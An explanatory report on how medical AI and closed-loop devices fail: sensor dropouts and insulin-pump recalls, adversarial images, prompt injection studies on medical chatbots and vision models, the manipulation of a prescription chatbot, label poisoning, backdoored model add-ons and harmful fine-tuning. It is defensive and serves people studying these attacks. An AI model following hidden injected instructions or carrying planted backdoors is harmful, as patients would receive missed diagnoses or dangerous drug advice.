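Many models need a number for every input, so software often fills gaps before the model runs. It may repeat the last reading, insert a typical value, or draw a straight line between the readings on either side. Any of these can hide a fault that staff would have noticed. Repeating the last reading turns a dropout into a stuck value, and inserting a typical value can make a sick patient look healthier. If a laboratory loses a septic patient's blood sample and the software substitutes an average white cell count, the risk score comes out too low, and nothing on the screen shows that the count was filled in.

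Developers sometimes give the model an extra input that marks a value as missing. This works only while values go missing for the same reasons as in the training data. If doctors order a certain blood test only when they are worried, a missing result normally means that nobody was worried, but it doesn't mean that if the laboratory's computer has failed.

Filling in missing values is sometimes reasonable. A patient's temperature an hour ago is usually a fair estimate of the temperature now, and a model that needed all of its hundred inputs would rarely run. But the software should show which inputs it estimated and how old the values are, and it should stop reusing a value after a time that depends on how fast the measurement can change. An hour is far too long for glucose after a meal, for example.

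### Checking a single sensor

The simplest check is whether a reading lies in a physiologically possible range. Some countries measure glucose in millimoles per litre, where a normal value might be 7. Software designed for mg/dL can reject a 7 because it would be impossibly low for a patient who is awake and well. However, the range has to be wide enough to include unusual readings such as 45 mg/dL, because software that discarded one would hide an emergency.

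A second check measures how fast readings change. If the limit is 4 mg/dL per minute, readings five minutes apart may differ by at most 20 mg/dL, so a jump from 120 to 290 fails. An identical value for an hour also suggests a fault, probably a stuck sensor, because a working sensor's readings vary slightly. Neither test detects a slow loss of accuracy. An error that grows by 1 mg/dL an hour adds less than 0.1 mg/dL between readings but reaches 48 mg/dL after two days.

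Software can also predict the next reading from earlier readings, insulin doses and meals, then calculate the residual, which is the difference between the predicted and actual readings. One large residual suggests a spike, and a long run of residuals in the same direction suggests a bias. But an infection or an unrecorded meal can produce the same pattern even when the sensor works. And if the software starts each prediction from the latest reading, the predictions drift with a slowly failing sensor and the residuals stay small. All these checks are also weak against someone who falsifies readings but keeps them within the limits.

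### Voting among three sensors

When two sensors disagree, one of them is probably wrong, but the software cannot tell which. With three, it can use the value on which at least two agree. Suppose that each sensor is wrong 1% of the time, that the errors are independent, and that the vote fails whenever two or more sensors are wrong. The probability of failure is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

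or about 0.03%, compared with 1% for one sensor. The first term covers the three ways in which exactly two sensors can be wrong, and the second covers all three being wrong.

Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's errors come from a cause that affects all three together. Shared errors then occur 0.1% of the time, and each sensor has independent errors another 0.9% of the time. The probability becomes

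0.001 + 0.999 × (3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³) ≈ 0.00124

or about 0.12%, four times as high. Shared errors account for roughly four-fifths of it, so more sensors of the same kind hardly help. Five sensors with a three-of-five vote would still fail 0.10% of the time, whereas halving the shared errors of the original three would bring the rate down to 0.07%.

Three pulse oximeters on one cold hand share a cause of error, and so do three glucose sensors from one faulty batch. Sensors that work on different principles are therefore a better check than several of the same kind. Few people would wear three glucose sensors, so the practical check is a fingertip blood test, which has little in common with a sensor under the skin. But the sensor's reading lags behind blood glucose, so a difference between the two during a rapid rise doesn't prove that either is faulty.

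### When an insulin controller loses its readings

Insulin pumps made by the US company Tandem Diabetes Care can run on a personal profile with preset background insulin rates. According to the FDA, the control software, Control-IQ+, increases, decreases or suspends this background insulin based on measured and predicted glucose, and can also give an extra correction dose. Tandem's quick-reference card for Control-IQ says that if the software predicts a glucose level above 180, it calculates the dose that would bring the level to 110 and delivers 60% of it. Automatic corrections are at least an hour apart.

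Closed-loop devices depend on their sensors. The FDA describes a suitable response when a sensor disconnects, in which the device alerts the user and continues treatment at a predetermined level. In an insulin pump, that level is the background rate in the user's personal profile.

Many gaps in the sensor signal last only minutes, so a designer may let the pump hold its current rate for a while before it returns to the preset one. Suppose a patient's preset rate is 1 unit of insulin an hour, one unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the controller had raised the rate to 3 units an hour when the signal disappeared. Holding that rate for 15 minutes delivers an extra half unit, which lowers glucose by a further 25 mg/dL. Holding it for three hours delivers six extra units, enough to lower glucose by 300 mg/dL.

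Holding the last setting is just as dangerous if the controller had suspended insulin because glucose was falling, since no reading would arrive to restart delivery. Short suspensions are a normal part of control, but a long one can soon lead to ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood. Pumps deliver fast-acting insulin in small amounts, so the patient has little in reserve when delivery stops. The same danger arose in early 2024, when a Tandem phone app kept crashing and restarting, which drained pump batteries until some pumps shut down. The FDA had counted 224 reported injuries by 15 April.

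The pump must also handle the gap correctly when readings return. In February 2025, Tandem began a recall of 85 Mobi pumps because their software filled gaps incorrectly. According to FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025), the pump calculated the wrong glucose trend if the level was above 255 at the start or end of a gap, so it could give too much or too little insulin. The controller doses for the predicted level, so a wrong trend can change the dose. Suppose glucose has fallen from 280 to 260 during a 20-minute gap. If it keeps falling at that rate, it will reach 230 in half an hour, and under the 60% rule the correction is 1.4 units. If the software instead calculates an equally fast rise, it predicts 290 and gives 2.2 units.

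Tandem told customers to turn off Control-IQ+ and keep using the pump with their personal profile. This preset mode was the fallback for a software error as well as for a lost sensor. It is a limited fallback because a fixed schedule cannot respond to illness or exercise, and the patient has to test and correct their glucose by hand.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers follow IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for developing closed-loop controllers, and refers them to its clauses on fallback modes, alarms and data logs. The standard covers adaptive controllers and neural networks (IEC, 2007), so a manufacturer can apply it to a controller that learned its behaviour from data. The FDA also wants manufacturers to simulate sensor dropouts and to verify that users can do what a fallback requires of them.

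### Readings that are wrong but plausible

In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors gave falsely low readings. Abbott (2025) traced the problem to one of several production lines. About 3 million sensors from that line had gone to the United States, and Abbott estimated that half had already expired or been used. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem as of 7 January 2026. Abbott said none of the deaths occurred in the United States. These are reported cases, and the sensors may not have caused all of them.

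A patient who trusts a falsely low glucose reading may eat sugar or skip insulin, which raises their actual glucose further. The FDA's notice describes such decisions by patients. An automated pump that received the same readings would cut insulin without anyone deciding to.

A lost reading is easier to handle than a biased one because the device can detect the loss and switch to the preset rate. Readings from a biased sensor look normal because they are possible, change at a normal speed, and arrive on time. The control loop makes the error even harder to see. If the sensor reads 120 too low and the controller steers the reading to 110, the real glucose level is 230, but the patient's screen shows excellent control all night. The best clue may be that the pump has delivered much less insulin than usual, but that can also happen after exercise.

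Designers can limit the damage from falsely high readings more easily than from falsely low ones. *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled due to risk of incorrect high glucose* (epocrates, September 2024) described falsely high readings in certain lots and two injuries. Suppose such a sensor leads the controller to predict 210 when the real level will be 130. For the patient in the earlier example, the full correction of 2 units would bring the real level down to 30, but the pump gives 1.2 units, which brings it down to 70. A cap on doses therefore helps. The equivalent protection against falsely low readings would be a minimum insulin rate, which would endanger patients whose glucose really was low.

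The FDA advises patients to use a blood glucose meter when sensor readings don't match their symptoms or expectations. This sensible advice depends on someone noticing a mismatch, and moderately high glucose may cause few symptoms at first. Abbott found the fault through internal testing. Scheduled meter checks would catch some biased sensors that patients do not suspect, but would require the finger pricks that these sensors are meant to replace. The FDA also recommends that pump manufacturers evaluate recalls of any marketed sensor they build into a closed-loop device.

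### When a safety check stops the insulin

Checks can also fail, including an insulin pump's check for an occlusion, a blockage that keeps insulin from reaching the patient. In November 2026, Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reported an FDA announcement that certain Tandem Mobi pumps were detecting blockages that did not exist. The pumps then stopped delivering insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and resumed treatment. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October 2026.

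Suspending delivery does little harm if a blockage is real, because the insulin is not getting through anyway. After a false alarm, though, the suspension itself deprives the patient of insulin, which is the harm the check should prevent. Under the FDA's guidance, designers should consider how quickly a user can respond before a hazard develops, and a patient who is asleep may not press a button in time to restart delivery. A pump that sounded the alarm and cautiously retried delivery might do better, although designers would have to make sure that insulin held back by a real blockage could not arrive all at once.

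An earlier Tandem fault had even less to do with insulin. The Mobi pump vibrates for alerts using a small motor, and software monitors the motor's current. FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* explains that the software could wrongly detect a motor failure, after which the pump stopped delivering insulin and disconnected from the glucose sensor and the phone app. Tandem had reported four serious injuries by 4 November 2025. The designers had chosen the most drastic response to a failure in a part that the treatment did not need. A pump that cannot vibrate is less safe, because the patient may miss an alert, but it can still sound one and deliver insulin.

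Without comparable figures for use, the injury counts for these faults cannot show whether false alarms or false readings are more dangerous.

### Drug infusions in intensive care

An intensive care patient may receive several intravenous drugs at once, each from its own pump. One may be noradrenaline, which keeps blood pressure from collapsing. Its effect fades within minutes, so even a brief interruption can be dangerous. But a nurse is usually close by, whereas someone with an insulin pump may be alone at home.

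Suppose a controller adjusts noradrenaline using a pressure sensor connected to an artery. If staff raise the bed by 20 centimetres and leave the sensor on its stand, the column of fluid between the patient and the sensor makes the pressure read about 15 millimetres of mercury too high. The controller lowers the dose, and the patient's real pressure falls. An arm cuff would reveal the error because its reading does not depend on the sensor's height.

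A preset rate works for insulin but is less useful for noradrenaline. A patient's background need for insulin is fairly predictable from day to day, but the need for noradrenaline can change within an hour, so a rate chosen in the morning may be wrong by noon. If the blood pressure signal disappears, it is usually safer to continue at the last rate based on good readings and call the nurse at once.

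When a closed-loop device hands control to a nurse, the nurse may have had little warning that the patient was getting worse. The FDA points out that such a device can keep a measurement stable by changing the treatment, so the monitor's alarm never sounds. If a patient is bleeding internally, the controller may keep raising the noradrenaline while the pressure on the screen stays normal. The device has to show the dose as well as the pressure. At a handover, it should report how much drug it has given, how the vital signs have changed and why it changed mode. Before automatic control resumes, it should ask staff what treatment they gave by hand, or it may treat the patient twice for the same problem.

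The safety of an infusion depends on how staff work as well as on the pump. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* project included an analysis by Mark Sujan of how intensive care staff manage infusions. Sujan used the functional resonance analysis method, which maps the activities in a job and how each depends on the others, to find where ordinary variations could combine into a failure. For an autonomous pump, such a map would include a nurse changing the syringe, a doctor revising the target and a colleague moving the bed. The method is qualitative, so it can suggest where a fallback might fail but not how often.

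### Holding, reverting or calling a person

A device can hold its last setting through a brief gap if that setting was based on good readings and was not extreme. During a longer gap, it should switch to a preset mode, provided that a clinician has been able to choose one that stays safe for hours. A person has to step in when the device cannot determine the true value or cannot deliver the treatment. For the insulin pump, these principles give the following responses.

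| Fault | First response | If it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Single spike | Ignore the reading and hold the last safe setting | Treat the sensor as unreliable and return to the preset rate |
| Short dropout or late reading | Hold the last safe setting | Return to the preset rate and sound an alarm |
| Stuck value | Return to the preset rate and sound an alarm | Replace the sensor |
| Suspected bias or slow loss of accuracy | Ask for a blood test and limit automatic doses | Return to the preset rate and replace the sensor |
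| Reading from another patient | Return to the preset rate and sound an alarm | Check the doses already given |
| Blocked tube or dead pump | Sound an urgent alarm | Give insulin by another method |

When a sensor is stuck or the readings come from another patient, holding the controller's last setting is a mistake because that setting may already be based on the wrong readings. The preset rate avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on recent data.

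If the tube is blocked or the pump is dead, software cannot supply the missing insulin. For the false motor failure, Tandem advised users to keep a backup ready, such as an insulin pen or syringe, and to switch to it when the pump stopped.

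## Images, records and text crafted to mislead a model

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered on purpose to mislead a model. A failing sensor's errors don't depend on the model that receives them, but a person altering an input can choose the error that misleads the model most and keep it within the limits that catch many sensor faults.

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues described the threat to medicine in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019). In their example, a classifier identified a photographed mole as benign with more than 99% confidence. After they added a pattern too faint for a person to see, the classifier identified the mole as malignant with 100% confidence.

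### How a tiny change can reverse a result

An attacker finds such a pattern by solving an optimization problem. Let *x* be the input, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, *y* the correct answer and *f*(*x*) the model's output. The loss *L* measures how wrong the output is. The attacker searches for the change *δ* that will

maximize *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) subject to |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *i*

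The limit *ε* is the most that any one pixel may change. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) used limits from 2/255 of the brightness scale, which is almost invisible, to 32/255, which anyone can see.

Changes this small can matter because an image has so many pixels. A simple model might multiply each of 50,176 pixels (224 × 224) by a weight and add the results, with weights that are all the same size but some positive and some negative. Random noise mostly cancels out. If the attacker instead brightens every pixel with a positive weight and darkens every pixel with a negative one, the changes all push the sum the same way, moving it about 224 times as far as random noise of the same strength typically would. Real image models are more complicated, but Curl and colleagues cite earlier work that traces these models' weakness to similar behaviour. Testing a model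 with random noise therefore tells a hospital little about how the model would handle a deliberate change.

Other kinds of data have the same weakness. Finlayson and colleagues give examples in which rotating a photograph, replacing words in a note with synonyms or choosing different billing codes changes a model's output. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, a paper on models that classify heart tracings, notes that researchers have found single patterns that cause a network to misclassify any sample they are added to. An attacker with such a pattern would not need to prepare a new one for each patient.

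A risk score based on records has fewer numbers to alter, and the changes have to look plausible rather than be invisible. Such scores are easiest to mislead near a threshold. In a logistic model, the weighted inputs add up to the logarithm of the odds. Lowering a patient's risk from 12% to the alert threshold of 10% takes a shift of 0.2 in that sum, whereas lowering it from 60% takes a shift of 2.6. Finlayson and colleagues point out that borderline cases are also the hardest to review afterwards, because experts may disagree about the right answer.

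Testing a record-based model for these weaknesses used to require a specialist. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) had AI agents do the testing. Each agent received a trained model, patient data and written instructions for four tests, two of which measured how easily altered inputs change the prediction. The trained models predicted either breast cancer or death in intensive care, and Eniolade built three versions for each task, with increasingly strong defences. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 runs correctly, at total costs of $12 and $8 respectively. An agent based on an older model, GPT-4o, completed 11 of 18 and cost $27.

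Such tests cost less than a dollar a run, so a hospital can afford to repeat them whenever a vendor updates a model. An attacker could run agents for just as little, but the agents in these tests started with the model file and the data, which an outsider would first have to obtain. The combined security scores ranged from 55.6 to 90.4. They do not measure how easily someone could injure a patient, and they rely on weights that Eniolade proposed in earlier work and nobody has independently validated.

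### Access and motive

An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which changes to an input will mislead it. Without a copy, the attacker can test changes on a substitute model trained on the original's answers. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) describes an early experiment of this kind, in which more than 84% of the inputs altered to mislead the substitute also misled the original.

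The attacker also has to get the altered input to the real model. Staff who enter data can do this directly. Patients can alter only the data they supply themselves, an opportunity that Chang and colleagues connect with the rise of telemedicine. Outside criminals can exploit known weaknesses in hospitals' image archives and outdated operating systems.

Most of the people Finlayson and colleagues describe would act for money or for a patient's benefit. If an insurer paid for removing a mole only when an algorithm judged it malignant, a clinic could alter the photograph. A company could alter images taken after treatment if a regulator accepted an algorithm's measurements as evidence that a drug works. A doctor convinced that a patient needs an opioid might word the record so that the insurer's risk score stays low. None of these people needs to intend harm, but the patient may still undergo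 unnecessary surgery or have a false diagnosis in their record.

Chang and colleagues cite a US prosecution of 193 people, 76 of them medical professionals, over healthcare fraud that caused $1.6 billion in losses. The fraud was not an attack on AI, but it shows that some people with legitimate access to patients' data are willing to falsify them for financial gain.

### Confidence thresholds and second models

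A hospital might let software act only when the model is at least 95% confident. In the mole example, this rule would have accepted both the correct answer on the original photograph and the wrong answer on the altered one. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. It rises from 0.7 when that probability is 50% to 4.6 when it is 1%, so an attacker who maximizes the loss also raises the model's confidence in the wrong answer. A threshold still stops clumsy attempts and borderline cases that nobody has tampered with, but it offers little protection against someone who can keep altering the input until the model's confidence is high enough.

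A second model is also a weaker check than it seems because, as with sensors, agreement is reassuring only if the errors are independent. If a scan altered to fool the first model has a 70% chance of fooling the second, their agreement offers almost no reassurance when someone has tampered with the scan. Security researchers call it transfer when an input altered to fool one model also fools another, which happens because models trained on similar data come to rely on similar features.

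Curl and colleagues measured transfer, which is how often inputs designed to fool one model also mislead others. They tested seven image models and four sets of medical images, in 3,500 combinations of model, data, attack and size of change. Inputs designed to fool one model misled others of the same family about 81% of the time, rising to 92% when the researchers designed the inputs using several models at once. Transfer rates were higher between transformers, a newer type of image model (91% to 93%), than between convolutional networks, the older type (72% to 82%).

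These figures are probably too high for real products. The researchers used models trained on everyday photographs, did not train them further on medical images, and counted every wrong answer after the change as a success. Such models might have misclassified many of the images without the change. The results for transformers suggest this, because the success rate had almost no correlation with the size of the change, and larger changes should fool a model more often. The researchers also did not test transfer between the two families, though the paper on questionnaire systems cites research that found transfer between different designs.

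A second product trained on much the same scans is a poor fallback. A simple score may be no better if it uses the same altered values, because linear models are also vulnerable, according to the electrocardiogram paper. A useful fallback uses different information, such as a repeat heart tracing, a new blood sample or a radiologist's reading of the scan.

### Prompt injection

An attacker can also mislead a language model without any calculation. The model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and any attached documents as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell which parts to obey. In prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in material the model reads, and the model follows it. For example, a sentence the doctor never sees could make a model leave out an allergy when it summarizes a referral letter.

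The 94.4% success rate that health news often repeats for prompt injection attacks comes from Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*. They wrote 12 consultations in which a patient asks a chatbot for advice, and chose an unsafe recommendation for the attack to elicit in each. In one, a pregnant patient has nausea and the unsafe recommendation is thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects. They tested three small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, running each model through every consultation three times with a hidden instruction and three times without.

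The models gave the unsafe advice in 102 of the 108 dialogues with a hidden instruction and in 4 of the 108 without one. In all six dialogues where the hidden instruction failed, Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide. Two turns later, the unsafe advice was still present in 75 of the 108 dialogues. In October 2025 the researchers repeated the thalidomide case with a refined attack, testing GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet five times each. The attack succeeded in 14 of the 15 attempts.

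Lee and colleagues report that 33 of 36 attacks (91.7%) succeeded in the most dangerous scenarios. But they list five such scenarios with nine attacks each, or 45 in total, so they may have swapped this figure with the 93.3% they report for the next level of harm. Either way, more than nine in ten attacks succeeded.

The study has more important limits. The researchers inserted the instructions themselves, so 94.4% is the attack success rate once an attacker has reached the model's input. That access might require a malicious browser extension or a compromised plug-in. No clinician checked the advice, and three repetitions of 12 consultations provide less information than 108 different ones. Newer versions of the models may respond differently.

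Hidden text can also be part of an image. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested models that read both images and text. They made 594 attacks using images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, including CT scans, ultrasound, endoscopy and tissue slides. The hidden text was an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy, and in some versions it was so small or faint that a person would probably miss it.

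| Model | Cancers missed without hidden text | Cancers missed with hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

These general-purpose models already missed too many cancers for clinical use before the attack, even though the researchers had chosen cases in which the cancer was easy to see. The attack still caused a large increase in missed cancers in every model.

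Somewhat newer models gave similar results on surgical video. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 100 clips and eight tasks, such as finding a polyp or a forgotten gauze sponge. When misleading text stayed on the screen throughout, the accuracy of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell from 80% to 50%, and that of Qwen 2.5-VL fell from 70% to 16%. Text stating that there was no bleeding made the models miss real bleeding, and text stating that there was bleeding made them report it where there was none. Gemini 2.5 Pro's output sometimes included a warning that the text did not fit the video. Hospitals should log and investigate such warnings.

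Defences that rely on the model's own judgement have only partly worked. Clusmann and colleagues had a second copy of each model check the first one's answer for malicious content, but this did not help three of the four models. Instructions to behave ethically cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 65% to 28% but did not help the other models. Zhang and colleagues asked models to reason step by step about bleeding. This raised one model's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% and lowered another's from 50% to 37%, although with only ten clips these differences are uncertain.

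Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* describes a larger experiment on unsafe instructions in general, in which researchers led by Mount Sinai tested 20 models on 601 prepared cases. Brief reminders to verify or escalate a dangerous request reduced harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%. Reminders are easy to add and worth using, but a system that still makes a harmful choice in one case out of ten needs limits that do not depend on the model's wording or judgement.

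### The prescription service in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes the renewals as routine and guideline-based. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reported that the security firm Mindgard had manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot. After the researchers gave it false information, the chatbot tripled the usual dose of the opioid OxyContin, recommended methamphetamine as a treatment and said that covid vaccines had been suspended. Mindgard had told Doctronic about the flaws in January, and its researchers said in March that the flaws were still there.

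The researchers typed the misleading text themselves instead of hiding it in a document, but both methods exploit a model's inability to separate information from instructions. They did not show that anyone could obtain a dangerous prescription. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026), Doctronic replied that the pilot system is different from the public chatbot. The pilot system can only renew drugs that a patient already takes, from a fixed list of 190, and it checks prescriptions and doses against outside databases. It cannot renew controlled substances such as OxyContin. Mindgard said that it could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed.

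If Doctronic's account is accurate, its design is sound, because the limits lie outside the language model and no conversation can add OxyContin to the list. However, a database can confirm an old prescription but not how the patient feels today, so a patient who wants a renewal can still conceal a side effect, as patients can with a doctor.

Human review is a further barrier during the first phase of the pilot, when doctors check every recommendation. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. These figures come from everyday use, so they do not measure how the system handles manipulation. KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reported that the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills.

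HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Utah has since kept the program but removed two drugs from the list. The state has also let another company, Nolla Health, use AI to write new prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. The patient supplies both the face scan and the medical history. After the first 500 patients, a doctor will check at least 10% of prescriptions once a month, so a single manipulated prescription could have up to a 90% chance of escaping review. That risk is tolerable for acne cream, whose side effects are mostly redness and dryness, but accepting it for a blood thinner would be reckless.

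### How likely such attacks are

In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. The evidence since then comes mainly from laboratories and simulations. The Doctronic test involved a live product, but security researchers ran it. Laboratory success rates measure how often an attack works once the attacker has gained access, chosen a target and delivered the input, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a hospital will face an attack.

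Sceptics can also argue that an attacker usually has easier options. Someone who can alter a scan on its way to the model could often replace it with another patient's scan, and a fraudulent clinic can bill for a treatment it never gave. Finlayson and colleagues expect subtle attacks to appear when checks block these simpler frauds. For instance, if an insurer starts to verify whose mole is in a photograph, a dishonest clinic has a reason to alter the right patient's photograph instead of submitting someone else's.

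The main reply to the sceptics is that there may be few confirmed cases only because few people could recognize one. A faint pattern in a scan is invisible, and Lee and colleagues note that manipulated advice is hard to distinguish from a model's normal behaviour. If hospitals would notice only 1 attack in 20, they would have about a 36% chance of missing all of 20 attacks, but less than a 1% chance of missing all of 100. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence against occasional attacks and stronger evidence against frequent ones, unless hospitals would notice even fewer than 1 in 20.

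Prompt injection is the most urgent of these concerns for most hospitals. An attacker only has to place text in something the model will read, with no need for mathematics or a copy of the model, and agents increasingly read outside documents. Altering images or signals takes more skill and usually gains the attacker less. Falsified records rank between the two because fraud already gives people a reason to produce them.

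### Isolating the case and its source

Suppose an AI product clears a CT scan from an outside imaging centre, and a radiologist then sees an obvious tumour. The cause is probably an ordinary error, but the radiologist notices faint lettering in a corner of the image. The hospital should withhold the AI's result and quarantine the scan by storing it where no other model or user can open it by accident. It should also stop sending scans from that centre to the AI and list those the AI has already read. Scans from the hospital's own machines can still go to the AI if they arrive by a different route.

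The patient still needs a diagnosis, and it should come from the original data.

| Suspect input | Independent reading |
|---|---|
| Scan | A radiologist reads the copy stored on the scanner, or staff repeat the scan if none exists |
| Heart tracing | A nurse records a new one on another machine, and a doctor reads it |
| Laboratory value in the record | The laboratory reads the result from its analyser or tests a new sample |
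| Letter or note read by a language model | A clinician reads the document and confirms important facts with its sender |

When a stroke is suspected, there is no time to retrieve the original file first. A radiologist should read the available scan at once, and someone else can look for the original in the meantime.

Finlayson and colleagues suggest checking for tampering by storing a hash of the data when a machine captures it. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and in practice any change to the file gives a different code. If the code for the file the model received differs from the stored one, the file changed after capture. The cause may be harmless compression, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate but does not prove an attack. A matching hash does not rule out manipulation before capture, such as a camera held at a misleading angle or a false medical history.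 The hospital also has to store the codes where an intruder cannot replace them.

If the suspect input reached an agent, staff should immediately withdraw its power to order, message or change records, and review everything it did after reading the input. Asking the agent to correct itself in the same conversation is risky, since most of the unsafe advice in the experiment by Lee and colleagues persisted in later turns. Staff would do better to close the session, clear any stored memory and start again without the suspect input. Black Book Research's *Black Book Report Warns Hospital AI Adoption Is Outpacing Cybersecurity Controls* (2026), a market-research announcement, recommends requiring human approval for all medication and clinical orders, and giving no agent broader permissions than the staff role it supports.

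Before deleting anything, the hospital should save the original file, the input as the model received it, the output, the model's version, and the logs showing who sent the file and what the agent did. Staff should not paste suspicious text into an incident report that another language model will summarize, because that model might also follow any instructions in the text.

The hospital also has to keep the suspect input out of retraining. Many hospitals automatically collect recent cases to update their models, so an altered scan stored with the AI's wrong answer would become tampered training data. Marking the file in the archive is not enough if copies have already reached the analyst's database or the vendor.

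### When one suspect case is enough

A single suspect case justifies stopping the whole service if inputs for many patients arrive by the same route, the system acts before a person checks, and the hospital cannot isolate the source. An agent that has changed a prescription after reading a hidden instruction meets the first two conditions if it reads documents for every patient. Staff should then stop it from acting for any patient, unless they know where the text came from and can block it. Clinicians can write the orders themselves, and the agent may continue to draft text only if a clinician checks each draft against the documents it was based on.

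Under the stopping rule, even a weak suspicion of an attack can justify stopping the system. In the earlier example with the good fallback, a faulty system harmed 12 patients in 1,000, and the threshold for stopping was a 40% chance of a fault. If an attacker could raise that harm to 82 in 1,000 and the other figures stayed the same, the threshold would fall to 5%.

The altered CT scan from the imaging centre does not meet this standard, because the hospital can block the centre and radiologists read every scan. If the same lettering appeared on scans from the hospital's own machines and nobody could trace it, blocking one centre would no longer help. Even then, the hospital would need to stop the whole service only if the software also cleared scans that no radiologist read. An insulin controller that receives readings someone may have falsified should again fall back to the preset rate.

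Hospitals should not shut down an AI service automatically whenever an input looks suspicious. Most such alarms will be false, and an attacker who knew the rule could take down the service by sending one suspicious-looking file. Software can immediately quarantine the case and suspend an agent's actions, but a person should decide whether to stop a service that other patients need.

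## Poisoned training data and tampered models

Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. A scan altered to fool a model affects one patient, whereas a poisoned model can give wrong results for patients for as long as it stays in use, even when their data is unaltered. An attacker can also alter the finished model file instead of the training data. In both cases, the model may still pass the tests hospitals usually run.

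### Errors confined to one group

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 500 patients with pneumonia, 25 of them under 20. The model used to catch 80% of cases at every age. After someone tampers with the training labels, it catches 10 of the 25 young patients instead of 20. Overall, it now catches 390 of the 500, or 78%, and chance could easily explain a drop of two percentage points.

Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) carried out this kind of attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, using 26,684 chest X-rays. They chose one group at a time, such as women or patients under 20, changed a share of its pneumonia labels to "no finding", and trained a model on the result. When they changed 75% of the labels for young patients with pneumonia, the model missed significantly more pneumonia in that group, but its overall performance did not change significantly. The AUC for young patients did not change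 significantly either, which can happen when every score in a group falls but the ranking stays the same.

The paper's claim that these attacks are undetectable is too strong. A hospital with correct labels would see the rise in missed cases if it counted them separately for each age group. It should compare each group's miss rate with that group's past results, because comparing groups with one another is less reliable. With half the labels changed, the miss rate among young patients was still 4 percentage points below the overall rate, and with three-quarters changed it was 5 points above. An attacker who chose a share in between could make the group look average.

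The attack works best when the model can tell from an image which group a patient belongs to. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers relabelled a quarter of one group's positive cases as negative. Accuracy did not fall significantly where the model had trouble telling the groups apart, because it could learn the right pattern from everyone else's images. For the same reason, *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) proposes removing signs of the patient's sex from lung CT data before training as a defence. This kept differences in error between the sexes small even when the researchers flipped many of one sex's labels.

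### Errors that wait for a trigger

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a mark in the corner of an image. Ordinary test images don't contain the trigger, so measuring accuracy on them won't detect the backdoor.

In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) put backdoors into four medical image models by altering only a small add-on that adapts a general model to a particular task. Developers often share these add-ons online. With one poisoned add-on, a model classified 81.3% of ordinary covid X-rays correctly, compared with 82.2% with a clean one. When an X-ray contained the trigger, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer 99.6% of the time. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the trigger worked 82% to 100% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by more than three percentage points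 in only one.

An attacker who uses a backdoor needs access twice, once to plant it and once to put the trigger into a patient's data. The trigger in Khan and colleagues' experiments included a patch of 24 by 24 pixels, so it was easier to spot than their emphasis on imperceptible noise suggests. When they tried to repair the model by using a small set of clean images to train a replacement add-on, the trigger still worked 5% to 67% of the time. A hospital that finds a backdoor should therefore replace the model instead of trying to clean it.

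Language models can also pass general tests while giving dangerous advice. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 summaries of real patients' notes, paired with either normal or harmful answers, and tested it on about 200 others.

| Advice from GPT-4o | After normal training | After poisoned training |
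|---|---|---|
| Recommends covid vaccination | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Recommends a dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% |

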